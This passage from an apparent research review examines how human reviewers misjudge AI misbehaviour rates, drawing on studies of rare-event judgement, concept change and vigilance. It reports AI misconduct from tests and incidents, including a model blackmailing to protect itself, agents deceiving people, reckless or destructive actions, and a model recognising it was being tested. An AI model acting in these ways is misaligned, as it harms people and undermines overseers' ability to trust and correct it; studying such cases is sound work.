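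One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Among people who read the odds, 36% took the risk, compared with 72% of those who learned by sampling. Those who sampled behaved as though the rare loss mattered less than it did.

Much of this comes from small samples. Participants typically pressed each button seven or eight times. Someone who tries a gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs one time in ten. A later meta-analysis by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), covering more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people, found that small samples were the largest cause of the difference between choices based on description and choices based on experience. Some difference remained even when sampling error was almost eliminated.

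The same arithmetic applies to users of AI agents. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one action out of 1,000, and 100 users each approve 500 actions. About 61 users will see no harmful action, 30 will see one, and 9 will see two or more. The average rate of harm seen across all 100 users will be close to the true rate, but most of them will have experienced the agent as perfectly safe.

Longer experience reduces this sampling error, but only slowly when failures are very rare. If the rate were one in 100,000, a user would have to approve about 69,000 actions to have an even chance of seeing at least one failure. Almost everyone would therefore have the same personal experience whether the true rate was one in 100,000 or zero.

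In *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events and the contingent recency effect* (2009), Barron and Yechiam found that people could overestimate the probability of a rare event while giving it too little weight in their choices. A user might therefore say in a survey that agents go wrong fairly often, and still approve the next 50 requests without reading them. This makes it risky to infer users' beliefs from how carelessly they approve actions, or to expect that correcting those beliefs would make them careful.

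Red-teamers also learn from experience, but failures may be common enough in the cases they see that nobody overlooks them. They have difficulty applying what they have learned to a different mix of cases. People who only read about AI failures are closer to Hertwig's participants who read the odds, who tend to give rare events too much weight. However, a news story usually gives readers an example without any odds.

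### The dispute over contrived tests

Researchers disagree about whether tests such as the blackmail scenario mislead people. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too heavily on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They say research on scheming risks the same mistakes. On this view, people can take a few striking transcripts as evidence of a general tendency that nobody has measured.

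Defenders reply that such a test shows that a model's safety training can fail even when nobody tells the model to do harm, and that it was never meant to show how often this happens. Anthropic describes its later case studies as concrete examples of threats that would otherwise be abstract. Once researchers have an example of an agent altering records or hiding a code change, they can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. The original study also reported that models generally preferred ethical ways to reach their goals when they had any.

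The defenders are right about what a successful search can show. Suppose researchers try 10,000 different scenarios and publish the first that makes a model blackmail someone. If the scenarios are independent, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^10,000

where q is the share of possible scenarios that would work. The search would succeed about 10% of the time if q were one in 100,000, 63% of the time if it were one in 10,000, and practically always if it were one in 1,000 or one in ten. A single success is therefore decent evidence that such scenarios are not vanishingly rare, but it can barely distinguish one in 1,000 from one in ten. Readers would need to know how many scenarios the researchers tried before they could learn even this much.

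Repeating the successful scenario, as in the 100 runs that produced 96 blackmails, gives a precise estimate for that scenario but almost no information about others. As with attacks, the rate in ordinary use also depends on how often the situation arises.

If a situation arises in one ordinary session in 100,000 and the model misbehaves in 80% of those sessions, the situation leads to misbehaviour in one ordinary session in 125,000. A red-team test of that situation estimates only the 80%. Critics can fairly ask the test's designers what real situation it represents and how often that situation might occur, because ordinary users can't judge how worried to be from the 80% alone.

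The critics' claim about readers is harder to test, but the older experiments make it plausible. Fortune (2025) told its readers that Anthropic had limited the models' choices and that the scenarios were fictional. It also encouraged them to generalise by quoting the researchers' view that similar results across companies were "a sign of a more fundamental risk from agentic large language models". Participants who knew that the prison guard was atypical generalised even without such encouragement, so the caveat alone probably did not stop Fortune's readers from doing the same. Nobody seems to have measured whether articles like this one raised readers' estimates of how often AI misbehaves.

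Researchers can therefore fairly defend a red-team test by saying it was never meant to measure how often AI misbehaves, but saying so does little to stop people from misreading the result. Readers who see the word "contrived" know to discount the result, but not by how much. Since many of Enke's participants did not think of the missing evidence at all, reporting how many scenarios the red-team researchers tried, and how many produced no misbehaviour, seems more promising than another general warning.

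Old results can also mislead because people may remember a rate long after it has stopped being true. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that agentic misalignment was one of several problems Anthropic found while assessing its Claude 4 models during training. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. A reviewer who still thinks of 96% as "the blackmail rate" would be wrong about newer models even in the scenario that produced that figure.

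The real incidents of 2026 show that the critics would be wrong to dismiss alarming tests. AISI notes that goal-directed deception had until recently been largely theoretical, and its agents then tried to deceive real people without being told to. But these incidents do not show that the blackmail scenario is a good forecast of real misbehaviour. Anthropic's investigation of its own four incidents found no goals beyond the assigned task. Claude took reckless steps to complete exercises that people had given it, whereas the model in the blackmail scenario acted to protect itself. A collection of vivid failures can therefore lead reviewers to misjudge what kind of misbehaviour to expect, as well as how much.

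Contrived tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to report full results from a set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real situation. The set also contained many variants of only three scenarios, so a model that recognised one as a test would probably recognise the rest. Reviewers should be equally cautious about concluding that a model never misbehaves because it passed such tests, or that it often misbehaves because it failed them.

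Contrived tests are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often they misbehave in ordinary use. Claude Mythos Preview's rate of destructive actions was 18–25%, against 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6 under the same conditions. If Mythos Preview is also about half as destructive in ordinary use, the test is informative even when nobody knows either model's ordinary rate. This assumes that the improvement carries over to ordinary use, and it may not, since a model may improve in the situations its developers test and stay the same elsewhere. But that is a much weaker assumption than treating 18–25% as the ordinary rate.

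### Comparing red-teamers with other people

No survey or experiment from 2025 or later appears to compare what red-teamers or safety staff believe about how often AI misbehaves with what other users believe. The claim that red-teaming inflates these beliefs therefore rests on research about other topics. That research makes it likely that people who see mostly red-team results overestimate the ordinary rate, and that many users whose agents have never visibly failed underestimate the risk or act as if it were zero. It can't be used to estimate the size of either error.

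Comparing the two groups' estimates would not show whether red-team results inflate beliefs. Safety staff may have seen incidents that their companies have not published, so a higher estimate could reflect better information. They may also have been worried before they took the job, though randomly assigning new reviewers would solve that problem here too. Researchers would still need a measured rate of misbehaviour to compare the estimates with.

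The survey's wording would also matter. "How often does AI misbehave?" doesn't specify a denominator, so a red-teamer might reasonably answer for red-team attempts. A better survey would describe one kind of misbehaviour, then ask how many of 10,000 ordinary sessions and how many of 10,000 red-team attempts would show it. Red-teamers who keep the two settings separate should give a much lower number for ordinary sessions, even if they find failures every day.

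## Does rarity ever make people see more misbehaviour?

An estimate of how often AI misbehaves also depends on what the reviewer counts as misbehaviour, which can change without anyone deciding to change it. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reported that people can widen a category as clear examples of it become rare. They then call more borderline cases bad, whereas the low-prevalence effect leads people to call fewer of them bad.

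### Dots, faces and research proposals

In the first of seven experiments, 21 Harvard students judged whether each of 1,000 dots was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and each appeared for half a second. For one group, half the dots always came from the blue half of the range. For the other group, that share fell from 50% in the first 200 trials to 6% after trial 350. Nobody told the students whether their answers were right. In the last 200 trials, the second group was more likely to call an in-between dot blue than it had been at the start, while the first group's answers had barely changed.

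The remaining experiments varied the instructions, the pace and direction of the change, and the material.

| Material and condition | People | Share of targets | Size of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 21 | 50% to 6% | 12.5 |
| Dots, with a warning that blue would become rarer | 39 | 50% to 6% | 21.7 |
| Dots, with no request / a request to be consistent / a request and a bonus | 91 | 50% to 6% | 22.0 / 27.8 / 15.3 |
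| Dots, gradual / sudden fall | 37 | 50% to 6% | 15.9 / 15.3 |
| Dots, rising share | 22 | 6% to 50% | −8.1 |
| Threatening faces | 48 | 50% to 6% | 4.8 |
| Unethical research proposals | 84 | 33% to 4% | 5.1 |

The regression coefficient in the last column measures how far people with a changing mix diverged from people with a stable one over the session, as the items became bluer, more threatening or less ethical. Positive values mean that the category widened. The coefficients help compare conditions within an experiment, but they cannot be converted into a number of extra cases flagged.

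Neither a warning nor a request to be consistent prevented the shift. Students who heard the request shifted more than those who did not. Adding a $10 bonus for the five most consistent students made the coefficient about 30% smaller than with no request, and a larger bonus might do more. Levari and colleagues tried these measures only on dots, so it is unclear whether a warning would help with ethical judgements, where people can consult a principle.

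The research-proposal experiment most resembles grading AI transcripts. Students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals, with no time limit. One clearly ethical proposal was to ask people to list cities they would like to visit. An ambiguous one was to give people a plant, tell them it relieved itching, and record their reaction when it caused itching. A clearly unethical one was to ask people to lick frozen human faeces. The three kinds were equally common at first. For one group, the unethical proposals then became rare, with only about three in the last 72 trials. These students rejected ambiguous proposals more often than they had at the start.

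Like many transcript graders, the students read text, applied a standard with no clear cutoff and never learned whether they had been right. But the proposals averaged 25 words and stated everything openly, while an agent's misbehaviour may be hidden in dozens of pages. The experiment is therefore relevant to what graders count as misbehaviour, but hardly relevant to whether they find the evidence. The students also had no written rules to follow, though a grader might.

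It is hard to say whether the students became less accurate. The researchers had earlier asked 361 people to rate the proposals from 1 (definitely forbid) to 7 (definitely allow), and classed a proposal as ambiguous if its average rating was above 4 and at most 6. On average, the raters leaned towards allowing these proposals, so students who rejected more of them moved away from the raters' view. However, the raters had also read a mixed set, and the researchers had provisionally classed more than a quarter of it as unethical. If the mix affects judgement, it presumably affected the raters' judgement too.

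In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020) repeated the dot and ethics tasks with 60 younger and 60 older adults. The older adults' judgements shifted less in both tasks, perhaps partly because they tended to repeat their previous answers.

### Judging a case against its neighbours

One explanation is that people judge each case by comparing it with the others they have seen. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe a version called range-frequency theory, in which a judgement combines a case's position between the mildest and most extreme cases with its rank among all of them:

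judged severity = w × position in the range + (1 − w) × rank

Here w is the weight on the range. Suppose a transcript has a severity of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and w is one half. In a red-team set where half the transcripts are worse, its position on the scale and its rank are both 0.5, so its judged severity is 0.5. In ordinary use, where perhaps 4% are worse, the same transcript's position stays at 0.5 but its rank rises to 0.96, which raises its judged severity to 0.73.

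The theory also predicts that adding a few cases that are more extreme would offset the change. If the worst transcripts had a severity of 20, the same transcript would be only a quarter of the way up the range, and its judged severity would fall to about 0.61. Albrecht and Spektor report that Levari tested this in 2022 by making the rare category's examples more extreme, which reduced or eliminated the widening. But they also cite studies in which rarity widened people's idea of an overweight body for women and not for men. Comparison with neighbouring cases can't explain that difference by itself.

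Someone following the formula for the best threshold would instead become less willing to call a case misbehaviour as misbehaviour became rarer. A small neural network that Albrecht and Spektor trained on a changing mix of cases shifted in the same direction, favouring whichever category had become common.

### Feedback can reverse the shift

Concept change seems to contradict the low-prevalence effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) produced both effects with the same dots by changing only the feedback. So the apparent contradiction doesn't depend on comparing different tasks, such as searching a cluttered image and judging a single item.

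The analysis covered 51 people who judged online whether dots were blue, once with feedback after every trial and once without. In each condition, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after 200 trials. Once blue was rare, people called fewer dots blue with feedback and more dots blue without it. In both conditions, their criterion for calling a dot blue shifted, while their ability to tell blue dots from the others stayed much the same. In a pilot, the shift was about twice as large with feedback as without (1.2 against 0.6 standard deviations).

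Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to behave consistently but rely on different information depending on whether they get feedback. A reviewer who misjudges 20% of bad cases and 20% of good ones will make 100 misses and 100 false alarms in 1,000 cases if half are bad. If only 10% are bad, the same error rates produce 20 misses and 180 false alarms. A reviewer who gets feedback learns that nine in ten mistakes are now false alarms, and becomes more reluctant to flag. A reviewer without feedback notices only that the share of cases they flag has dropped from 50% to 26%, and may conclude that they have become too reluctant and start to flag more.

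A second experiment, with 48 people and shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave the same result with one exception. People who had first done the task with feedback did not widen the category when the feedback stopped. They seem to have kept the strict criterion they had learned while targets were rare.

Feedback that emphasises misses can also make people over-report. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which summaries that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report cancer, even though it was rare. A company that tells its reviewers about every failure they missed but none of their false alarms might make them too ready to report misbehaviour.

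### Later tests found less widening

With more realistic material, removing feedback has usually ended the conservative shift without producing a liberal one. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, collected judgements of skin lesions from 803 people on a medical labelling app. In each block of 80 images, either 50% or 20% showed skin cancer. With feedback, people were clearly more conservative at the lower prevalence. Without feedback, the average criterion was 0.34 at 50% and 0.31 at 20%, which is slightly more liberal at the lower prevalence, but the difference was far from significant. The analysis included 2,080 pairs of blocks, so it would probably have detected a large effect.

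The blood-cell experiment with novices and professionals, *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), likewise found no significant shift without feedback. Among people who began without feedback, the criterion moved from 0.04 to −0.09 for novices and from 0.37 to 0.31 for professionals as the share of cancerous cells fell from 50% to 20%. Both changes were in the liberal direction, and the groups had only 13 and 9 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small widening.

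The road-hazard videos show no sign that drivers widened their idea of a hazard when hazards became rare. Without feedback on individual clips, drivers became slightly less willing to report hazards, though the shift was not significant. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed the data using danger ratings from 48 other drivers, on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimated how dangerous a clip had to look before drivers reported a hazard half the time. When hazards became rare, this threshold rose by 0.30 with full feedback and by 0.13 without it.

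Search tasks can give mixed results. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), people looked for a letter T among Ls, and the T was present in 80% or 20% of displays. With feedback, 106 people missed more Ts when Ts were rare. Without feedback, 98 other people missed Ts at about the same rate when they were rare, but raised more false alarms. Cox interprets the extra false alarms as concept change, but if people had become more willing to report a T, they should also have missed fewer. The result could equally mean that they had become worse at the task.

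In the blood-cell study, Lyu and colleagues argue that people most reliably widen their idea of a target when they get no feedback, do not know the base rate and have no clear standard for what counts. This fits most of the results. Whether a cell is cancerous has a correct answer, while people can reasonably disagree about where blue begins, and the researchers had told the drivers that hazards would be rare. But knowing that targets will become rarer is not enough to prevent widening, because the students whom Levari and colleagues warned still widened their idea of blue.

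### An agent reads a file it did not need

Suppose somebody asks an agent to correct the date format on a website. While looking for the right code, the agent opens a spreadsheet of customers' addresses. It doesn't change or copy anything, and goes on to fix the dates. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether opening the file was misbehaviour.

The table compares how often a reviewer would flag a case like this before and after moving from a red-team project, where half the transcripts are bad, to ordinary use, where 1% are bad. These predictions are inferred from experiments in which people judged dots, proposals, lesions or cells. None of the experiments involved AI transcripts.

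| Explanation | Feedback after every verdict | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer learns that bad cases are rare | Less often | Less often if they already know the rate, otherwise no change |
| The reviewer compares the case with its neighbours | More often, unless feedback outweighs the comparison | More often |
| The reviewer tries to stay consistent | Less often, because most mistakes are now false alarms | More often, to make up for flagging so few |
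| The reviewer keeps the leaning learned in red-team work | Somewhat less often, but more than a reviewer new to the work | About as often |

A reviewer who got feedback would probably let the agent's detour pass. Transcript graders usually get none, and without it their standard for misbehaviour would most likely widen modestly or not at all. They generally know that misbehaviour is rare in ordinary use, which works against widening, but "reading more than the task required" is at least as vague as "blue". That standard has much less room to drift when the agent emails the addresses to a stranger.

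The skin-lesion study supports the idea that a bias can carry over from one block of cases to the next. After a block with 50% cancers and feedback, people were more willing to call a lesion cancer, and this effect was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first. The time between blocks, sometimes more than a day, did not significantly change the effect. Blocks without feedback had no reliable influence on the next one. Red-teamers often get something like feedback, because they know what they were trying to provoke, so they may well carry a bias into ordinary work. They would not have the strict criterion that prevented widening in the shape experiment, because people learned that criterion from a stream in which targets were rare.

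A leftover leaning towards flagging and a widened category of misbehaviour would both lead to too many flags. A company could tell them apart by recording verdicts on similar borderline cases before and after the move. A reviewer with only a leftover leaning would flag the unneeded file about as often as during the red-team project, while a reviewer whose category had widened would flag it more often.

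Reviewers could judge misbehaviour more narrowly when it becomes more common. When blue dots became more common, students stopped calling some in-between dots blue. Similarly, a reviewer who joins a red team after months of ordinary transcripts might stop objecting to an unneeded file once the other transcripts show agents stealing passwords.

### Drift and higher standards

Levari and colleagues point out that some categories should depend on what else is available, while others should not. A shopper who finds no yellow bananas can sensibly count a speckled one as ripe. But police officers should not start treating jaywalking as assault just because violent crime has fallen, and a radiologist should not find tumours in healthy patients just because tumours have become rare.

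Reviewers of AI sometimes rank transcripts against each other and sometimes judge them by a fixed standard. If a team has time to investigate the 20 worst transcripts each week, the one with the unneeded file belongs on the list whenever nothing worse has happened. But if the team is deciding whether an agent broke a rule, or which of two models misbehaves more, the answer should not depend on the neighbouring transcripts.

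A team can also have good reasons to raise its standards. It might learn that agents that open unneeded files often go on to leak them, or it might start giving agents access to medical records, which makes the same carelessness more dangerous. Either reason would apply equally to an old transcript with the same features and risks. So one test for drift is whether the reviewers can state their reason for the stricter standard and would apply it to their earlier cases. Drift also leaves no record of the change. By contrast, CAISI changed its definition openly when it rewrote its benchmark's rule against looking up information, so anyone comparing results from before and after can allow for that.

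This matters most when a company counts misbehaviour over time. Suppose that in January reviewers read 10,000 transcripts, of which 200 contain serious misbehaviour and 1,000 are borderline. They flag all the serious ones and 20% of the borderline ones, for a total of 400. In December they read another 10,000, of which only 50 are serious and 1,000 are again borderline. If they apply the same standard, the total falls to 250. If they now flag 35% of the borderline cases, the total is again 400, and the company sees no improvement although serious misbehaviour has fallen by three-quarters. If feedback has instead made them stricter about evidence, so that they flag only 5% of the borderline cases, the total falls to 100.

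Drift can hide a deterioration too. If serious cases became more common and reviewers therefore stopped flagging borderline ones, the total might hardly rise.

Counting serious and borderline cases separately would reveal much of this. The company could also ask its December reviewers to judge January's transcripts again. By their new standard, January's total would be 550, and the fall to 400 would match the true fall of 150 serious cases. But if they read those transcripts as a single batch, they would see January's mix again and might return to January's standard. The company would need to mix the old transcripts with new ones without telling the reviewers which were which. A fixed set of reference cases could serve the same purpose.

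## How does attention change during a long watch for rare failures?

A reviewer who misses more bad transcripts in the third hour than in the first may be losing concentration, or may have learned by then that hardly any transcripts are bad. Time on watch and rarity can both lower the hit rate, and most long watches for rare events combine the two, so it is easy to blame one for the effect of the other.

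### The clock task

In 1943 the British air force commissioned research into why airborne radar operators were missing submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025). The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test in which a pointer moved around a blank clock face, one small step each second. Volunteers watched it for two hours and had to report whenever it jumped two steps at once, which happened 12 times in each half hour, or once in 150 movements.

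The test produced a clear vigilance decrement. Volunteers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in later half hours. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people found it hard to stay attentive for so long.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of this research. It reports that Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the decline with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The effect of the break is good evidence that time on watch itself contributes to the decline. If people missed double jumps only because they had learned how rare they were, they should have kept missing them after a rest, since resting gave them no reason to think double jumps had become more common.

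### Learning how rare the signals are

Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), in *Signal Probability and Vigilance*, varied the share of signals in a 40-minute watch. Every two seconds, people saw a row of six disks and had to report any row with one slightly larger disk. Such rows made up 2%, 6%, 18%, 24% or 36% of the total, depending on the group. People in groups with more signals caught a higher percentage of them but also raised more false alarms, so they had a more liberal criterion for reporting one.

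Hits and false alarms both tended to fall during the 40-minute watch. Klein and Feltmate's summary of the data shows that the criterion for reporting a signal rose slightly over time, especially when signals were rare, while discrimination (d′) stayed the same. The share of signals affected the criterion much more than time did. Detection can also decline when targets aren't extremely rare. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched for images that stayed on screen slightly longer than the rest, and their detection rate fell clearly over time even though 10–20% of the images were targets.

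In experiments published in 1964 and 1967, Colquhoun and Baddeley showed that practice before a watch can make the decline in hit rate steeper. People who had practised with frequent signals expected many in the main watch too. When signals were rare, they gradually reported fewer, and their hit rate fell more than it did among people who had practised at the true rate. A reviewer who moves from a red-team set to ordinary transcripts has also practised with frequent signals.

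According to Klein and Feltmate, Craig (1978) found support for this explanation in 30 published studies. People at first report more signals than there are, then gradually come to report about as many as occur, which is known as probability matching.

Matching, which means flagging only as many cases as are bad, could produce a large decline in detection without any fatigue. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 reads a stream in which 1% of cases are bad. With a threshold of 1.0, midway between good and bad cases, the reviewer catches 84% of the bad cases and flags about 17 cases for every bad one in the stream. To match, the reviewer would have to raise the threshold to about 2.5, and would then catch only 32%. A reviewer who matches also ignores how harmful a miss is.

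A company could separate the two effects by checking whether its reviewers recover overnight. If they catch fewer planted cases each afternoon but do well again the next morning, time on watch is the more likely cause. If they still do badly the next morning, they have probably learned that bad cases are rare.

### The dispute over what declines

One view is that watching uses up limited mental resources, so people become less able to tell signals from everything else. Another is that people mostly become less willing to report a signal, or have lapses of attention in which they answer without taking in what is in front of them. All three changes lower the hit rate, but their other effects differ.

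| What changes | False alarms | Bad cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination falls | Rise | Mostly subtle ones |
| Criterion becomes more conservative | Fall | Mostly subtle ones |
| Lapses increase, and people answer "good" during them | Fall | Subtle and blatant ones alike |

The disagreement dates from 1963, when two research teams applied signal detection theory to long watches. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people adopted a stricter criterion, meaning they needed more evidence before reporting a signal. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, whose volunteers watched for brief pauses in a moving clock hand, found a fall in d′, the ability to tell signals from non-signals. In 1977 Swets, one of the theory's developers, reviewed about 30 further studies. The criterion consistently became stricter over time, while a significant fall in d′ was less common and was about 20% when it occurred.

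A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, covering 138 conditions from 42 studies, instead found that discrimination fell by an average of 0.71, with some loss in the great majority of conditions. See and colleagues divided each change by a measure of error in the comparison over time, so the figure is not comparable with the Hedges' g of −1.80 for the effect of rarity on the criterion. The loss was about 0.5 when people judged letters or numbers, as transcript graders do, and about 0.7 when they judged physical features such as brightness or loudness. These two figures are the published averages weighted by the number of conditions.

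Thomson, Besner and Smilek objected in 2016 that much of this apparent loss of discrimination could actually be a conservative shift, meaning that people become less willing to report a failure. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* why the two are hard to tell apart. A conservative shift should lower both hits and false alarms, but people who already raise almost no false alarms can't raise many fewer. Only the hit rate visibly falls, which looks like worse discrimination.

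Suppose a reviewer with a true d′ of 3 uses a threshold of 2.5 in the morning and 3.5 in the afternoon. The hit rate falls from 69% to 31%. The reviewer reads 100 good transcripts in each session and raises no false alarms, which is quite likely at these thresholds. With the standard correction for zero false alarms, the calculated d′ falls from 3.1 to 2.1, so the reviewer seems to have lost a third of their ability to tell bad transcripts from good ones, even though only the threshold changed.

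To test their objection, Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. For one group, some of the other words named animals without four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. Discrimination seemed to fall when the researchers analysed all the words together. When they compared only the four-legged animals with the other animals, the conservative shift remained but discrimination no longer fell.

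Fraulini and colleagues (2017) reply in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al* that this task is unsuitable for measuring either change. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the literature, and think it is unjustified to rule out a loss of discrimination across all kinds of watch. But they accept that very low false-alarm rates and lapses of attention can make discrimination seem to fall when it has not.

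### Separating lapses from judgement

Hit and false-alarm rates alone are too few measurements to separate discrimination, criterion, lapses and guesses. Researchers can separate them better by varying the strength of the evidence, because a lapse makes people miss even an obvious signal, while a stricter criterion mainly affects borderline ones.

Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, used this approach with a task closer to reading than most. They asked people to imagine monitoring a computer network. Every 1.5 seconds, four three-digit numbers appeared, and people pressed a key if the numbers as a group seemed to indicate malicious activity. Normal activity averaged 490 and malicious activity 510, with a lot of overlap, and 20% of the displays were malicious. The researchers analysed 180 people, comparing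 the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute watch. Their model was

chance of answering "malicious" = (1 − λ) × Φ((x − k)/τ) + λ × g

Here λ is the share of displays on which attention lapses, and g is the chance of guessing "malicious" during a lapse. On the other displays, the person estimates x, the average of the four numbers, with a random error of size τ, and compares the estimate with a cut-off, k. The function Φ turns the result into a probability.

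Lapses rose from about 5% of displays to 7%, and people guessed "malicious" in 56% of lapses, down from 70%. The cut-off stayed the same. The random error fell from 8.7 to 8.0, so people became slightly better at the judgement itself. These changes were small and partly offset each other, and the hit rate fell by only about one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance.

The cut-off stayed steady even though the participants had just practised on a set in which half the displays were malicious. But the researchers had told them that malicious displays would become less frequent and that 500 was roughly the dividing line. Gyles and colleagues suggest that a number is easy to remember and stick to. A written rule might also keep a transcript grader's cut-off steady, though few rules about misbehaviour are as precise as "above 500".

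Other experiments with numbers found much larger declines. Gyles and colleagues cite one in which the hit rate fell by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six. At most 2% of its displays were signals, so hit rates may fall more over time when signals are rare. But the tasks also differed in other ways, and this comparison covers only 12 minutes.

Two larger analyses of visual tasks also favour stricter criteria and lapses. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* tested 356 people on fast, noisy displays designed to encourage a loss of discrimination. It found decisive evidence for stricter criteria and more lapses, and against a loss of discrimination. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance* (Román-Caballero et al., 2022) reanalysed data from 553 people. According to Klein and Feltmate, evidence in those data for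 a loss of discrimination was replaced by evidence for lapses.

By contrast, *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) reports a large fall in d′ over 18 minutes among people without feedback, about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. It calculated d′ from hits and false alarms alone, so more frequent lapses might explain part of the fall. Discrimination probably does really decline in some demanding tasks, but the 1995 average likely overstates the decline.

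### Watching automation that seldom fails

Automation usually deals with problems itself, which gives the people supervising it another reason to stop looking. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system watched four gauges, which malfunctioned 16 times every ten minutes. The system normally corrected the faults, and participants had to catch any it missed.

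For half of the participants, the automation caught the same number of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 or 9. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9. The two groups did about equally well in the first block, but those with variable automation did significantly better in every later one. After the fourth block, they caught more than 80% of the faults that the automation had missed, while detection under constant automation stayed low. The automation then failed completely for the last 20 minutes. People who were used to constant automation improved, but still did worse than the other group.

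Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the difference to complacency, an unjustified assumption that the system is working well. Both groups had the same average number of failures to catch, and the group with variable automation caught more without steering or managing fuel any worse. The other group could apparently have watched the gauges more closely with little harm to their other tasks, so being busy doesn't seem to justify neglecting gauges that the automation usually handles.

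People whose automation had constant reliability did about equally badly whether it missed two faults per block or seven. This suggests that rarity did not cause the complacency, but there were too few people at each level to rule out a moderate effect. Even the more reliable system failed every five minutes on average, far more often than one would expect an AI agent to seriously misbehave in ordinary use.

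Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, report two experiments with 40 people in total. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting failures if the automation's reliability stayed constant. But when they had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

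*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) studied an automated system that failed only once in 30 minutes. More of the people who were also steering and managing fuel caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten. They also did worse than people who watched for engine faults without automation. People who had only the complex gauges to watch did equally well early and late. Another group, who did a simple visual task, got worse at detection over time even though they used no automation.

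This design prevents people from learning from earlier failures, but it can't completely separate the effect of time from the effect of rarity. By the last ten minutes, participants had also seen 20 minutes of faultless operation, which might reasonably have made them expect a failure less.

Users who let an agent work while they answer email resemble the people with three tasks. A transcript grader with nothing else to do is more like the people who watched only the gauges, who continued to detect failures well. So Passi and Singh's worry that a reliable agent makes its user complacent seems more justified for users than for graders.

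### When the evidence stays on the page

Mackworth's volunteers had about a second to notice a double jump, and a missed gauge fault in the 1992 flight simulation disappeared after ten seconds, so anyone who looked away at the wrong moment lost the signal for good. By contrast, a grader whose mind wanders past a copied password in a transcript can go back and reread the page. According to Klein and Feltmate, Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when signals remain in view.

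Loss of discrimination may also depend on how fast items arrive. In a 1979 experiment, Parasuraman found a loss when people had to compare each sound with a remembered standard at 30 sounds a minute, but not at 15. A grader who spends 20 minutes on a transcript judges three an hour, which is far slower than the pace in any of these experiments. They therefore give little reason to expect a grader's discrimination to fall within an hour or two, though they don't rule it out.

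Lapses could still matter, because rereading helps only graders who notice that they have drifted. A grader can scroll through a page of commands while thinking about something else and then count the page as read. A tired grader may also stop searching sooner and never reach the page with the password.

The effect of practice with frequent signals seems the most likely to carry over to grading transcripts, because it depends on what people expect and not on how long a signal lasts. Broadbent's conclusion doesn't necessarily count against this. A stricter criterion should reduce detection of lasting signals too, but those signals may be so obvious that even a strict observer reports them. Many bad transcripts are ambiguous however long the grader looks, so a stricter grader would pass more of them.

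A user watching an agent live may have only a few seconds to stop a command, while someone reading the transcript later can still find it in the log. The results on brief signals are therefore relevant to the live user. If that user catches fewer failures as a coding session goes on, the cause could be lapses in attention as well as growing trust in the agent.

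## What happens when most alerts are false?

A company can have software read every transcript and send human reviewers only the ones it flags. Reviewers then have less to read, and a larger share of what they see is bad. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts are bad, and the filter catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. Reviewers get 90 bad transcripts and 1,998 good ones, so 4.3% of their cases are bad. That is about 43 times the share in ordinary use, but about 22 out of 23 alerts are still false.

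If the next version of the agent misbehaves a tenth as often, the same filter will flag 9 bad transcripts and about 2,000 good ones, and its precision will fall below 0.5%. For half the alerts to be true at the original rate of misbehaviour, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 1,100 good transcripts.

### Alarms in hospitals

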